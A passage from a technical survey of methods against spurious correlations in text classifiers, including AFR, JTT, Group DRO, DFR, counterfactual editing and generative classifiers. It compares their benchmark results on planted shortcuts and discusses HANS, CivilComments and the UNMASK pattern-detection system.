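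*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) applies necessity and sufficiency to features in a classifier's last layer instead of to tokens. One such feature could represent a whole style, which no single word does.

### AFR: learning from held-out mistakes

AFR doesn't remove any text. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, start from the idea that a model which relies on a shortcut will do badly on counterexamples, so its mistakes show where they are. The method has two stages:

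1. Fine-tune a model in the ordinary way on 80% of the training data.
2. Run it on the other 20%, give each example a weight, and retrain only the last layer on these weighted examples.

The weight of held-out example *i* is

*w*ᵢ = β(*y*ᵢ) exp(−γ*p*ᵢ) / Σⱼ β(*y*ⱼ) exp(−γ*p*ⱼ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the first-stage model gives to the correct label *y*ᵢ. The factor β(*y*) is one divided by the number of held-out examples with label *y*, which stops common labels from dominating. The setting γ controls how strongly the weights favour mistakes, and at γ = 0 only the label frequencies matter. The second stage then minimises

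Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(−log *q*ᵢ) + η‖φ − φ₀‖²,

where *q*ᵢ is the retrained model's probability for the correct label, φ is the new last layer and φ₀ is the old one. The second term keeps the new layer close to the old one.

For example, among 100 held-out five-star reviews from Yelp data with "honestly" planted at λ = 0.8, about 80 have the word and 20 don't. Suppose the model gives five stars a probability of 0.9 when the word is present and 0.2 when it is absent. With γ = 2, the weights are proportional to exp(−1.8) = 0.165 and exp(−0.4) = 0.670. The 80 reviews with the word have a total weight of 13.2 and the 20 counterexamples without it have 13.4, so the two groups count almost equally. With γ = 4, the counterexamples would get about 80% of the weight.

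At λ = 1, all 100 reviews contain the word, so there are no counterexamples among them for AFR to upweight, whatever the value of γ. Some milder counterexamples remain, since a quarter of two-star reviews contain the word and a quarter of four-star reviews lack it. AFR should therefore help a little with the six shortcuts that use graded probabilities, but it should not help with concept correlation at full strength, where the aroma rating always agrees with the label.

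The form of the shortcut should affect AFR less than A2R or CR, because AFR works on the model's representation of the whole text. A style is no harder to reweight than a word, as long as the data contains counterexamples and the model still represents the real evidence.

AFR also needs most of the model's mistakes to come from the shortcut. That is doubtful on Yelp, where BERT gets more than a third of the reviews wrong even when "honestly" correlates with the ratings as it did in training. For many of these reviews, it is probably just hard to choose between neighbouring ratings, but AFR gives them extra weight too.

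Qiu and colleagues found another limit using photographs of celebrities, where hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature. The group with the second-lowest accuracy was 14 times as large as the group with the lowest, and it received much more of the total weight. They also trained a neural network to find weights that would balance the groups, using only the labels and the first model's predictions, but it failed. Training with AFR doesn't require knowing the shortcut, but the researchers used examples with a known spurious feature to choose γ and the other settings. On bird photographs, five such examples were nearly enough.

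Just Train Twice (JTT) is an earlier method based on the same idea. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a first model, collect the set *E* of training examples that it gets wrong, and train a second model that gives them more weight. As Qiu and colleagues write it, the second model minimises

*a* × (average loss on *E*) + (average loss on the other examples),

where *a* sets the extra weight. The first model must stop training early, because a fully trained one makes hardly any mistakes on its own training data. AFR avoids this by looking for mistakes in held-out data.

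JTT retrains every layer, so it can learn real evidence that the first model failed to represent. This takes about three times as long as ordinary training, while AFR adds only about 6% to ordinary training time. JTT should have the same trouble as AFR at λ = 1.

### Methods that need group labels

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) uses known groups instead of guessing them from mistakes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sort the training data by label and spurious feature, as for worst-group accuracy, and minimise the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

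min over θ of max over *g* of (1/*n*_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓᵢ(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and *n*_g is the number of examples in group *g*. Every training example needs a group label, so someone must already know what the shortcut is.

This objective alone often achieves little, because a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, which brings the loss close to zero even in the worst group. On MNLI, where negation words are the spurious feature, Group DRO raised BERT's worst-group accuracy only from 65.7% to 66.4% with standard settings. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, Group DRO reached 77.7% and ordinary training reached 66.0%.

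Group DRO should work on any shortcut that people can label, including style, as long as every group has examples. In the Yelp data, five ratings and the presence or absence of "honestly" make ten groups. At λ = 1, the training set has no one-star reviews with the word and no five-star reviews without it, so Group DRO can't train on these two groups, which make up two fifths of the anti-test set. For concept correlation, 12 of the 16 combinations of palate and aroma rating have no examples.

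Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) can use new data to supply counterexamples that the training set lacks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a model in the ordinary way and then retrain its last layer on a small held-out set with equally many examples from each group. Both steps minimize the average loss. For a planted benchmark, researchers could easily make such a set by inserting the feature at random. DFR could then, in principle, work at λ = 1 on every type of shortcut, because the held-out set would contain the missing counterexamples.

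Retraining only the last layer assumes that the earlier layers still represent the real evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on photographs of land birds and waterbirds, where the background was the shortcut. When the background always matched the bird in training, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on images with a plain grey background. The model could recognise the birds well but gave too much weight to the background.

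Tests on images made of two halves showed a limit of DFR. The top half showed an easy digit, a 0 or a 1, that always matched the label in training. When the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, a new classifier could still identify it from the model's representation. The classifier did less well when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit. By analogy, DFR should do worst on text when an easy shortcut, such as the word "honestly", always matches the label in training and the real label, such as an exact star rating, is hard to infer from the text.

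*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) addresses this problem by retraining on features from all layers, since networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. Balanced data matter less than DFR's design implies. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports large gains even when the worst group is only a small part of the held-out set, though retraining still needs some examples from that group.

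### Modelling the bias or editing it away

The product-of-experts method needs a model of the bias. Researchers first train a model *b* that sees only the shortcut *s*. They then train the main model *m* so that the two together fit the labels:

*P*(*y* | *x*, *s*) ∝ *b*(*y* | *s*) × *m*(*y* | *x*).

At test time, these methods use only the main model, *m*. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, which planted digits in front of sentences, uses this approach. The formula splits the odds as Bayes' rule does for a planted shortcut, so it suits words planted at random within each label. If *b* already accounts for "honestly", the main model gains little by learning the word too.

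The method fails if the shortcut is perfectly reliable and *b* learns it perfectly. When *b* gives the correct label a probability of 1, the product is also 1 for any *m* that gives that label a nonzero probability, so the loss is zero and the main model learns nothing. This would happen with concept correlation at λ = 1 if *b* could predict the aroma rating perfectly.

The bias model is also hard to build when nobody knows the shortcut. One option is a small model that can learn only simple patterns, but Chew and colleagues cite research that found no fixed model size that reliably captures spurious correlations. A small model might detect "honestly" but miss formal writing, and could easily treat "awesome" as a bias too.

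Counterfactual augmentation adds counterexamples missing from the training data. A person or program changes the evidence in a text and its label but leaves everything else alone. For example, "Honestly, awesome mouthfeel" with five stars might become "Honestly, awful mouthfeel" with one star. Adding such pairs breaks the link between "honestly" and high ratings, even at λ = 1. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* mentions a 2021 version that uses a separate text generator for each label to write the counterfactuals.

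The editor has to know which words are evidence for the label. This should be easy when the planted feature is a single word or an opening sentence about a city. When the feature is author style, the editor must reverse the opinion and still write like Shakespeare, or the edited texts will have a style of their own that correlates with the new labels. Concept correlation is harder still, because the editor must change only the passage about palate. If it makes the whole review negative, it also changes the praise of the aroma, and the two ratings still agree.

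### Staying close to the pretrained model

Chew and colleagues studied how fine-tuning changes a model's internal representation of a word, using Amazon reviews filtered so that "movie" occurs only in negative ones. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards, they included "flawed" and "disappointing", which shows that the model had begun to treat a neutral word as criticism.

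Their remedy is to limit how far the model can move from its pretrained state. They tried four versions:

- Freeze the pretrained model and train only the output layer.
- Penalise changes in the representation of each token, by adding the cosine distance between its new and original representations to the loss.
- Penalise changes in the parameters, by adding Σᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)², where θ₀ are the pretrained values.
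- Freeze the pretrained model and train a set of extra input vectors along with the output layer.

The test reviews contained "book" or "movie", but the words had no planted link to the label. RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning was 53.3% accurate, close to chance. The four versions reached 77.3%, 85.7%, 91.3% and 92.9%, in the order of the list, compared with 95.6% for a model trained on unfiltered data. DFR reached 88.9%, although it had access to unfiltered data for retraining its last layer. This retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that fine-tuning had also damaged the earlier layers somewhat.

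These methods don't need group labels or counterexamples, so they could still help at λ = 1. But they assume that the pretrained model has no misleading associations already. They should work best on a word like "honestly", which a model can exploit only by giving it a new meaning for the task.

They should help much less against the category, style and concept occurrence shortcuts. A pretrained model probably already represents the difference between a country and a city, or between Shakespeare and Hemingway, and a new output layer can use that difference without changing any word's meaning. The output layer can even learn to use planted tokens this way, as it did in Grunenwald and colleagues' experiment with a frozen DistilBERT.

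## Robust methods and ordinary models compared

CR resists the planted shortcuts best of the three robust methods that Zhou and colleagues tested, and AFR hardly differs from ordinary BERT. But a Llama model with no special training usually does better than any of the three when the shortcut misleads.

The table gives accuracy for models trained at full strength (λ = 1). The columns for A2R, CR and AFR show the test score and then the anti-test score. The last two columns repeat the anti-test scores of BERT and Llama3-8b.

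| Shortcut and data | A2R | CR | AFR | BERT, anti-test | Llama3-8b, anti-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single term, Yelp | 0.533, 0.436 | 0.555, 0.448 | 0.641, 0.369 | 0.364 | 0.670 |
| Synonym, Yelp | 0.507, 0.457 | 0.545, 0.462 | 0.642, 0.439 | 0.448 | 0.691 |
| Category, Yelp | 0.505, 0.501 | 0.566, 0.480 | 0.642, 0.394 | 0.381 | 0.692 |
| Register, Yelp | 0.510, 0.212 | 0.536, 0.478 | 0.603, 0.420 | 0.415 | 0.610 |
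| Author, Yelp | 0.487, 0.161 | 0.496, 0.406 | 0.600, 0.336 | 0.333 | 0.556 |
| Single term, Go Emotions | 0.690, 0.502 | 0.693, 0.416 | 0.902, 0.208 | 0.203 | 0.493 |
| Synonym, Go Emotions | 0.665, 0.434 | 0.730, 0.568 | 0.904, 0.255 | 0.502 | 0.611 |
| Category, Go Emotions | 0.641, 0.632 | 0.802, 0.557 | 0.898, 0.477 | 0.337 | 0.873 |
| Register, Go Emotions | 0.675, 0.259 | 0.745, 0.641 | 0.886, 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.452 |
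| Author, Go Emotions | 0.596, 0.077 | 0.735, 0.547 | 0.734, 0.194 | 0.187 | 0.176 |
| Concept occurrence, Beer | 0.689, 0.534 | 0.686, 0.657 | 0.767, 0.618 | 0.664 | 0.770 |
| Concept correlation, Beer | 0.789, 0.620 | 0.786, 0.682 | 0.895, 0.669 | 0.695 | 0.501 |

### How the predictions held up

Place names barely affect A2R, which classifies a text from one selected sentence. Its accuracy gap is 0.004 on Yelp and 0.009 on Go Emotions, while BERT's gaps are 0.269 and 0.578. Zhou and colleagues suggest that A2R identifies the opening sentence as irrelevant and leaves it out.

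The scores support this explanation. A2R's accuracy on the Yelp reviews is about 0.50 regardless of the shortcut's direction, and A2R models trained on the word and synonym shortcuts get 0.48 to 0.50 on the original reviews. A model using only place names could get at most 40% accuracy, so A2R must mostly have been using sentences that contain opinions.

By the same reasoning, A2R should have ignored the added passage in concept occurrence, but its gap there is 0.155, larger than BERT's 0.124. This may be because a passage about aroma is full of opinions, unlike "I wrote this review in Tokyo". Nothing in A2R's training indicates that the label is about palate, so it could easily select a sentence about aroma, and the subject of that sentence is a clue to the rating.

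Style is A2R's main weakness, as expected. On Yelp, its gaps are 0.298 for register and 0.326 for author, both larger than BERT's. With the author styles reversed on Go Emotions, its accuracy is 0.077, the lowest score in the benchmark. The weakness remains when the shortcut is less reliable. At λ = 0.6, A2R's gap for author style on Yelp is 0.134, compared with 0.072 for BERT.

CR was expected to do well on register, and its gap there is 30% of BERT's on Yelp and 18% on Go Emotions. It was expected to fail on single words and place names, but its gap on those is also only 32% to 43% of BERT's. Across all 12 cases, CR's gap is between 18% and 47% of BERT's. CR scores words one at a time, which probably doesn't explain such an even reduction. CR may instead learn everything, including the shortcut, less thoroughly than BERT does.

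A2R and CR were not expected to help with concept correlation. Their gaps are smaller than BERT's (0.169 for A2R and 0.103 for CR, against 0.217), but only because they do much worse than BERT when the shortcut is in place. Their anti-test accuracy is also lower than BERT's.

AFR's gap is within 0.025 of BERT's in 10 of the 12 cases, including concept correlation, where AFR had no counterexamples. Both exceptions are on Go Emotions, where AFR's gap is smaller for place names (0.421 against 0.578) and much larger for synonyms (0.649 against 0.408). For synonyms, Zhou and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times their usual rate for AFR and five times the rate for BERT, so the poor result may come from the settings.

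AFR should have had a better chance at λ = 0.8, where the training data contain many more counterexamples, but its gap was smaller than BERT's in only four of the 12 cases. One possible reason is tuning. Qiu and colleagues chose AFR's settings on examples with a known spurious feature, and Zhou and colleagues don't mention doing this.

The planted word "honestly" also has similar SHAP values in the two models, contributing 1.514 towards five stars in AFR and 1.579 in BERT. A country's name contributes about half as much in AFR as in BERT (0.092 against 0.193), but this difference barely affects the gap on Yelp.

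### A hidden clue in the aroma passages

AFR's scores also point to a problem in the concept correlation data, where an aroma passage that contradicts the palate rating seems to raise accuracy. After training at λ = 0.6, AFR's accuracy is 0.864 with the contradictory passage but only 0.607 on palate reviews with no aroma passage. BERT reaches 0.879 with the contradictory passage, while no model in the benchmark scores above about 0.77 on the palate reviews alone.

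The way the anti-test set pairs the ratings could explain this. An aroma rating of 0.4 comes with a palate rating of 0.4 in the test set and 0.8 in the anti-test set. Zhou and colleagues don't say how they paired the mismatched training texts at lower λ. If they used the same pairing, a model could learn that an aroma rating of 0.4 means a palate rating of 0.4 or 0.8, and never 0.6 or 1.0. It would then choose between two ratings two steps apart, which is easier than choosing among four.

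In that case, the small gaps for concept correlation at λ = 0.8 and 0.6 don't show that the models ignored the aroma, because some of them may have learned both pairings. The results at λ = 1 are unaffected because the training data then contain no mismatched texts.

### Counting wins over BERT

Zhou and colleagues report a smaller drop than BERT's in 9 cases for A2R, 11 for CR and 6 for AFR. Their tables give 9, 12 and 6 by accuracy, and 9, 11 and 8 by macro F1, so the published tally mixes the two scores. Using one score throughout hardly changes the counts for A2R and CR. AFR's count rises to 8 by macro F1, but it means little because two of those wins have a margin of 0.001.

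A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, as the concept correlation results show, so the next table counts the cases, out of 12, in which each method has a higher anti-test accuracy than BERT trained at the same λ.

| λ in training | A2R | CR | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

CR clearly beats BERT when the shortcut is at full strength, but most of the advantage disappears once the shortcut is a little less reliable. On Yelp at λ = 0.8, BERT is as accurate when "honestly" suggests the wrong rating (0.542) as CR is when the word suggests the right one (0.540). BERT benefits much more from the added counterexamples, and it was already better at predicting review ratings.

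The comparison with Llama also depends on the score used. Zhou and colleagues say that A2R has a smaller drop than Llama3-8b on seven datasets, which is correct for macro F1. A2R has higher anti-test accuracy on only two, Go Emotions with the "honestly" shortcut (0.502 against 0.493) and concept correlation.

One of the Llama models has the highest anti-test score in 10 of the 12 cases. With "honestly" reversed on Yelp, the scores from highest to lowest are Llama2-7b (0.673), Llama3-8b (0.670), CR (0.448), A2R (0.436), AFR (0.369) and BERT (0.364), leaving out Llama2-13b, whose result there is probably an error.

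The two exceptions are the style shortcuts on Go Emotions, where CR wins by a wide margin. With the registers reversed, CR scores 0.641 and Llama3-8b 0.452. With the author styles reversed, CR scores 0.547 and the best Llama model about 0.30. CR also matches BERT on the ordinary test set for author style (0.735 against 0.737), so it gains robustness here without losing ordinary performance. This is the best result for a robust method in the benchmark, and it is consistent with the way CR selects scattered words.

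### What CR costs

CR is less accurate than BERT on every ordinary test set, by 7 to 11 points on Yelp, 10 to 13 on Beer, and up to 22 on Go Emotions. Some loss is unavoidable, because a model that ignores a shortcut can't benefit when the shortcut gives the right answer.

The original texts contain no planted word, so results on them better show how much accuracy CR loses relative to BERT. When "honestly" is planted in the Yelp training reviews, CR's accuracy on the original reviews is 0.460 and BERT's is 0.540. On Go Emotions, CR's accuracy is 0.501 and BERT's is 0.888.

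On Go Emotions, CR scores 21 points higher than BERT when the word is reversed and 39 points lower when the word is absent. For a user with a mix of both kinds of text, CR would be the better choice only if nearly two thirds of the texts had the word reversed. On Yelp, the break-even point is about half.

### Method or model?

The methods also differ in network size. A2R has 2 million parameters, BERT and AFR have 110 million, and CR has 219 million. CR's total is consistent with two BERT-sized networks, one to select words and one to predict the label.

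AFR is therefore the only method that can be compared fairly with BERT, and it makes almost no difference. A2R's small gaps and low accuracy could come from its sentence selection or from its tiny network. CR's low accuracy on Yelp might come from reading only part of each review, or from its settings, which Zhou and colleagues chose after "briefly trying out a few hyper-parameters".

Training CR's networks without the causal score and building A2R on BERT would have helped separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. The benchmark includes neither test, so it shows how these particular systems perform but not how well sentence selection or causal scoring works in general.

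### Editing the input instead of retraining

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* describes a method that leaves the trained model alone and changes its input. For each text, an editor makes one copy for every possible value of the shortcut. In the maths task, for example, there are three copies, in which the user approves of the solution, rejects it or is unsure. The model classifies every copy, and the method averages its predictions:

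*f*(*x*) = Σ over *s* of *w*ₛ(*x*) × *M*(*x* with the shortcut set to *s*),

where *M* is the model's probability for label 1 and the weights *w*ₛ add up to 1. The user's actual opinion no longer affects the result, because the method tries every opinion whichever one was in the text.

The weights affect how confident the averaged prediction is. In the earlier example, a perfect learner trained at *p* = 0.95 judges a solution that is 90% likely to be correct on its merits. The learner gives the solution a 32% chance of being correct with the negative opinion and 99.4% with either of the other two. Averaging the three predictions with equal weights gives 77%.

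Each opinion's ideal weight is its probability in the training data, given the rest of the text. For this solution, the negative opinion has a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 14%, and the other two have 43% each. The weighted average is then exactly 90%. This follows from the law of total probability, so it works for any solution.

An average with equal weights still ranks solutions in the right order, because each term rises with the solution's real merit. The researchers prove that any fixed weights give the same AUROC as the ideal ones if the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and the edits change only the shortcut.

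The method estimates the ideal weights without the training data by using the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text. This should work only if the model has learned how often such texts occurred in training. An automatic version therefore uses unlabelled test data to check whether the shortcut shifts predictions by at least 0.5 nats, whether one copy usually gets more than 80% of the weight, and whether the weights vary with the text in the way the model's predictions imply. If any check fails, it uses equal weights.

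### What the edits achieve

The researchers tested six instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. They fine-tuned each model with two objectives, predicting both the text and the label or predicting only the label. The table gives the average AUROC and then accuracy with the shortcut reversed, after training at *p* = 0.95. "Balanced training" means fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut is unrelated to the label.

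| Method | Maths, text and label | Maths, label only | Occupation, text and label | Occupation, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062, 0.059 | 0.077, 0.064 | 0.271, 0.292 | 0.378, 0.386 |
| Equal weights | 0.700, 0.519 | 0.676, 0.521 | 0.913, 0.783 | 0.945, 0.868 |
| Model's own weights | 0.745, 0.619 | 0.654, 0.522 | 0.930, 0.848 | 0.814, 0.680 |
| Automatic choice | 0.725, 0.597 | 0.676, 0.521 | 0.930, 0.848 | 0.945, 0.868 |
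| Balanced training | 0.688, 0.571 | 0.791, 0.715 | 0.938, 0.855 | 0.945, 0.863 |

On the occupation task, where gender is the shortcut, editing the input works about as well as balanced training. Without the edits, the models were wrong more than half the time.

The maths results are less convincing. The model's own weights beat balanced training in the first column (0.745 against 0.688), but balanced training on labels alone reaches 0.791, which no version of the editing method matches at this strength. Accuracy with equal weights is only about 52%, barely better than guessing. This is probably because two of the three opinions were associated with correct solutions in training, which biases an equal average towards "correct". In the idealised calculation above, a solution with a 20% chance of being correct would get an average of 55% and be marked correct.

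Training on a strong shortcut also seems to leave a model worse at the task itself. Editing out the misleading opinion doesn't make up for mathematics the model failed to learn. For models trained on labels alone at *p* = 0.75, equal weights raise the maths AUROC to 0.796, as good as balanced training. At *p* = 0.95, they raise it only to 0.676.

Here too, removing a shortcut lowered performance when the opinions agreed with the labels as they had in training. The uncorrected models in the first column had an AUROC of 0.961, while the automatic version had 0.725.

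Without fine-tuning, the same models still tended to agree with the user. On the reversed maths data, their AUROC was 0.113, and equal weights raised it to 0.609. Out-of-context prompting, an earlier method in which the model itself rewrites the input, reached 0.552. On the occupation task, equal weights raised AUROC only from 0.762 to 0.792, because the untuned models relied much less on gender. These models had no balanced-training comparison.

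The user must already know the shortcut and its possible values, which gives the method an advantage over A2R, CR and AFR. A system that searches for shortcuts, like the one Ravuru and Srivastava built, might supply this information. The edits must also be accurate. Swapping one opinion for another is trivial, but the biographies needed Claude Opus to rewrite them and Claude Sonnet to check the results. The method would work very well for shortcuts such as "honestly" or a place name. For Shakespeare's style, it would need rewriting that may change a review's rating.

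### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

Another proposal is to change what the model learns to predict. An ordinary, discriminative classifier learns *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of the label given the text. A generative classifier learns *P*(*x* | *y*), the probability of the text given each label, and picks the label that makes the text most probable.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative models are more robust than discriminative ones because they have to account for the whole text. A discriminative model can stop learning once a shortcut gives it the right answers on most of the training data, while a generative model must go on to learn the real evidence too. In the paper's measurements, the discriminative model's learning signal from typical examples soon faded, but the generative model's did not.

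Four of the five main benchmarks consist of images. The only text dataset is CivilComments, where the shortcut is the mention of identity groups. All models started from random parameters, without pretraining.

| Training on CivilComments | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discriminative | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| Class-balanced training | 90.1% | 58.1% |
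| Generative | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier has the best worst-group accuracy, but its average accuracy is almost 11 points lower. When Li and colleagues trained the same architecture both generatively and discriminatively, the discriminative version had a worst-group accuracy of only 35.7%, so the generative advantage was much larger in that comparison.

Kasa and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their planted-style experiment, generative GPT-2 had a lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every strength of the shortcut. On CivilComments, in the two larger versions trained from scratch, GPT-2 scored 0.271 to 0.367, while BERT scored 0.433 and 0.422. With pretraining, GPT-2 scored 0.328 and BERT scored 0.448.

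Their smallest generative model had a worst-group accuracy of zero, which they call a complete failure on the hardest group. Its accuracy of 0.886 and weighted F1 of 0.833 are what a classifier would get by labelling every comment "not toxic" if 88.6% of the comments were not toxic. The model probably learned nothing useful, and its score of zero is not evidence of a shortcut.

If the two test sets have a similar share of toxic comments, the generative classifier of Li and colleagues is less accurate on average than a model that labels no comments toxic. It may label too many comments toxic, which would improve its score on groups of toxic comments without making it less dependent on identity terms. The two teams also used different measures to select their models, which could account for part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues used accuracy averaged over the two classes, which rewards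 finding toxic comments, while Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which depends mostly on the far more common harmless comments.

Both teams also ran simulations with one real feature, one spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and noise. Li and colleagues compared two simple linear methods, one generative and one discriminative. The generative method ignored the spurious feature when the real feature was very consistent. When they made the real feature noisier, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one on both ordinary and minority examples. They conclude that neither approach is always better.

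Kasa and colleagues object that the linear generative method had an unfair advantage, because its assumptions nearly matched the simulated data and it needed no iterative training. They instead compared two small neural networks with 17,410 and 18,440 parameters, and the discriminative one did better than the generative one. They found the same with small transformers.

In theory, the two approaches should rely on a shortcut equally. By Bayes' rule, a perfect model of *P*(*x* | *y*), combined with the frequency of each label, gives the same predictions as a perfect model of *P*(*y* | *x*). Any difference must come from imperfect learning, so either approach can rely on the shortcut more, depending on the data and the model.

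Style may be an especially hard case for a generative classifier because it affects almost every word, while the sentiment may depend on only two or three. After identifying the style early in the sentence, a perfect model would not count later signs of it as new evidence about the label. An imperfect model could count the style again at each word, which would explain why GPT-2 did so badly on Shakespearean reviews.

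Kasa and colleagues consider a compromise more promising, in which the model learns to predict the text first and then the label. On CivilComments, the two larger GPT-2 models trained this way from scratch had worst-group accuracies of 52.9% and 54.0%, better than BERT, but the pretrained version had only 40.6%. Li and colleagues tried almost the same design on the same dataset and got 35.4%, no better than training on the label alone. Small differences on this dataset are not very informative when nearly the same method gives such different results.

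The fine-tuning experiments in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* provide a better test because they use larger pretrained models and shortcuts of known strength. Training on "text and label" is the same compromise in these experiments. When the shortcut was reversed and no correction was applied, training on both gave a lower AUROC than training on the label alone, for both maths (0.062 against 0.077) and occupation (0.271 against 0.378).

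## Whether planted shortcuts stand in for natural ones

A planted test is useful outside the laboratory only if a model that relies on a planted word such as "honestly" would also rely on the misleading patterns in its real training data. This inference assumes that the planted feature resembles natural ones, that its link to the label is about as strong as theirs, and that models treat both kinds alike.

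### Does a planted feature resemble a natural one?

Some planted shortcuts do stand in for natural ones. The planted word "honestly" in a Yelp review resembles "Spielberg" in a film review, a natural shortcut that *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* uses as an example. Neither word expresses an opinion, and a good classifier would ignore both.

Many natural features differ from planted ones. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on the context, such as negation words. A reader needs the "not" in "not good", although "not" alone doesn't settle whether a review is favourable. In their terms, the word is necessary but not sufficient for the prediction, so even an ideal model has to rely on it.

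All seven shortcuts in the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues are irrelevant to the task, so a model should always ignore them. A model that ignored negation, however, would misinterpret the text. Inserting "not" into reviews would also change their correct labels, so nobody could build a proper anti-test set for it that way. A training method that makes a model ignore planted words may therefore be wrong for negation.

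Planted shortcuts can still represent natural features that are irrelevant to the label, such as names, text length and the gender of the person in a biography. They also avoid a dispute over what "spurious" means. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts two definitions. Under the first, any feature that predicts the label by itself is spurious, which would include "excellent" in a positive review. Under the second, a correlation is spurious if it has no direct causal explanation. A randomly planted word is spurious under both definitions, while many natural features are spurious under only one.

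### Word overlap and HANS

HANS, the source of the word-matching pairs in Shortcut Suite, is the best-known test of a natural shortcut in language inference. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) wrote ten sentence templates for each of the three kinds of word matching it tests. For each kind, assuming that matching words mean entailment gives the right answer on pairs from five templates and the wrong answer on pairs from the other five. Each template produces 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000.

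BERT fine-tuned on ordinary MNLI was almost always right on examples where the rule works and rarely right where it fails. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", but BERT's accuracy on pairs of this type was 0%, when guessing would give 50%. People recruited online also found the sentences hard, averaging 76% on a sample of HANS, but unlike BERT they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%).

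McCoy and colleagues, unlike the makers of a planted test, left the training data alone and generated new test sentences. These are short and use a small vocabulary, so BERT might fail on them partly because they are unfamiliar. Adding 30,000 similar pairs to the training data mostly fixed the failure without lowering BERT's accuracy on MNLI (84.4%, against 84.1% before), so the model could learn the distinction. But it sometimes learned another shortcut. When the researchers left out passive sentences that are entailments but kept those that are not, BERT scored 0% on the omitted type, probably because it had learned that a passive first sentence means "not entailed".

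### Identity terms and CivilComments

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks drawn from real data, includes a version of CivilComments that marks which of eight identities each comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Splitting the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic ones makes 16 overlapping groups, and a model's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

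The correlation between identity terms and toxicity persists in the test data here, because the test comments come from different articles than the training comments but from the same kind of source. Only results broken down by group can therefore reveal the correlation's effect. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) takes good accuracy in the worst group to imply that a model does not tend to use identity as an indicator of toxicity. That inference is reasonable, but poor accuracy in the worst group doesn't imply that a model does tend to use identity this way.

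In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, ordinary BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians. A model that took religious words as a sign of toxicity should do well on that group and badly on harmless comments about religion. BERT may have scored low simply because it misses toxic comments, which are rare in the data, or because it learned to treat mentions of Christians as a sign of harmlessness. A planted test with the link reversed could distinguish between these explanations.

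A method can get a lower worst-group accuracy even when it does more to weaken a spurious correlation. Ravuru and Srivastava debiased a model by applying a product-of-experts method to the patterns their system had found. The model was more accurate on all eight groups of harmless comments, and less accurate on all eight toxic groups, than models debiased with simpler lists of patterns. They interpret this as a weaker association between identity and toxicity. Yet the model's worst-group accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for the model debiased with the simplest list, which contained only insults.

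### A correlation in the data is not reliance by the model

HANS and CivilComments both require someone to suspect a shortcut first. UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's automatic system, does not. In detail, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of Python code that returns true or false for any text, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code.
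2. The system runs each pattern on 5,000 training examples and keeps those that predict a label. A pattern must pass a significance test corrected for the number of patterns tried, raise the odds of the label by at least half, and do both again on held-out examples.
3. It checks whether the classifier gives the associated label too often when the pattern is present and the label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of the text while keeping the true label. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of the edited text without seeing the original label.
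5. The system counts the pattern as used if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, and by more than 3 points on average.

On MNLI, 625 proposals yielded 172 distinct working patterns, from which the system selected the ten mentioned earlier. BERT used nine of these and RoBERTa used six. The table shows six of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the label with the pattern divided by the odds without it. The falls in probability are in percentage points and appear to be those for BERT.

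| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share of the label's pairs | Fall | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | 15.0 | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | 7.9 | both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | 11.1 | both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | 6.8 | BERT |
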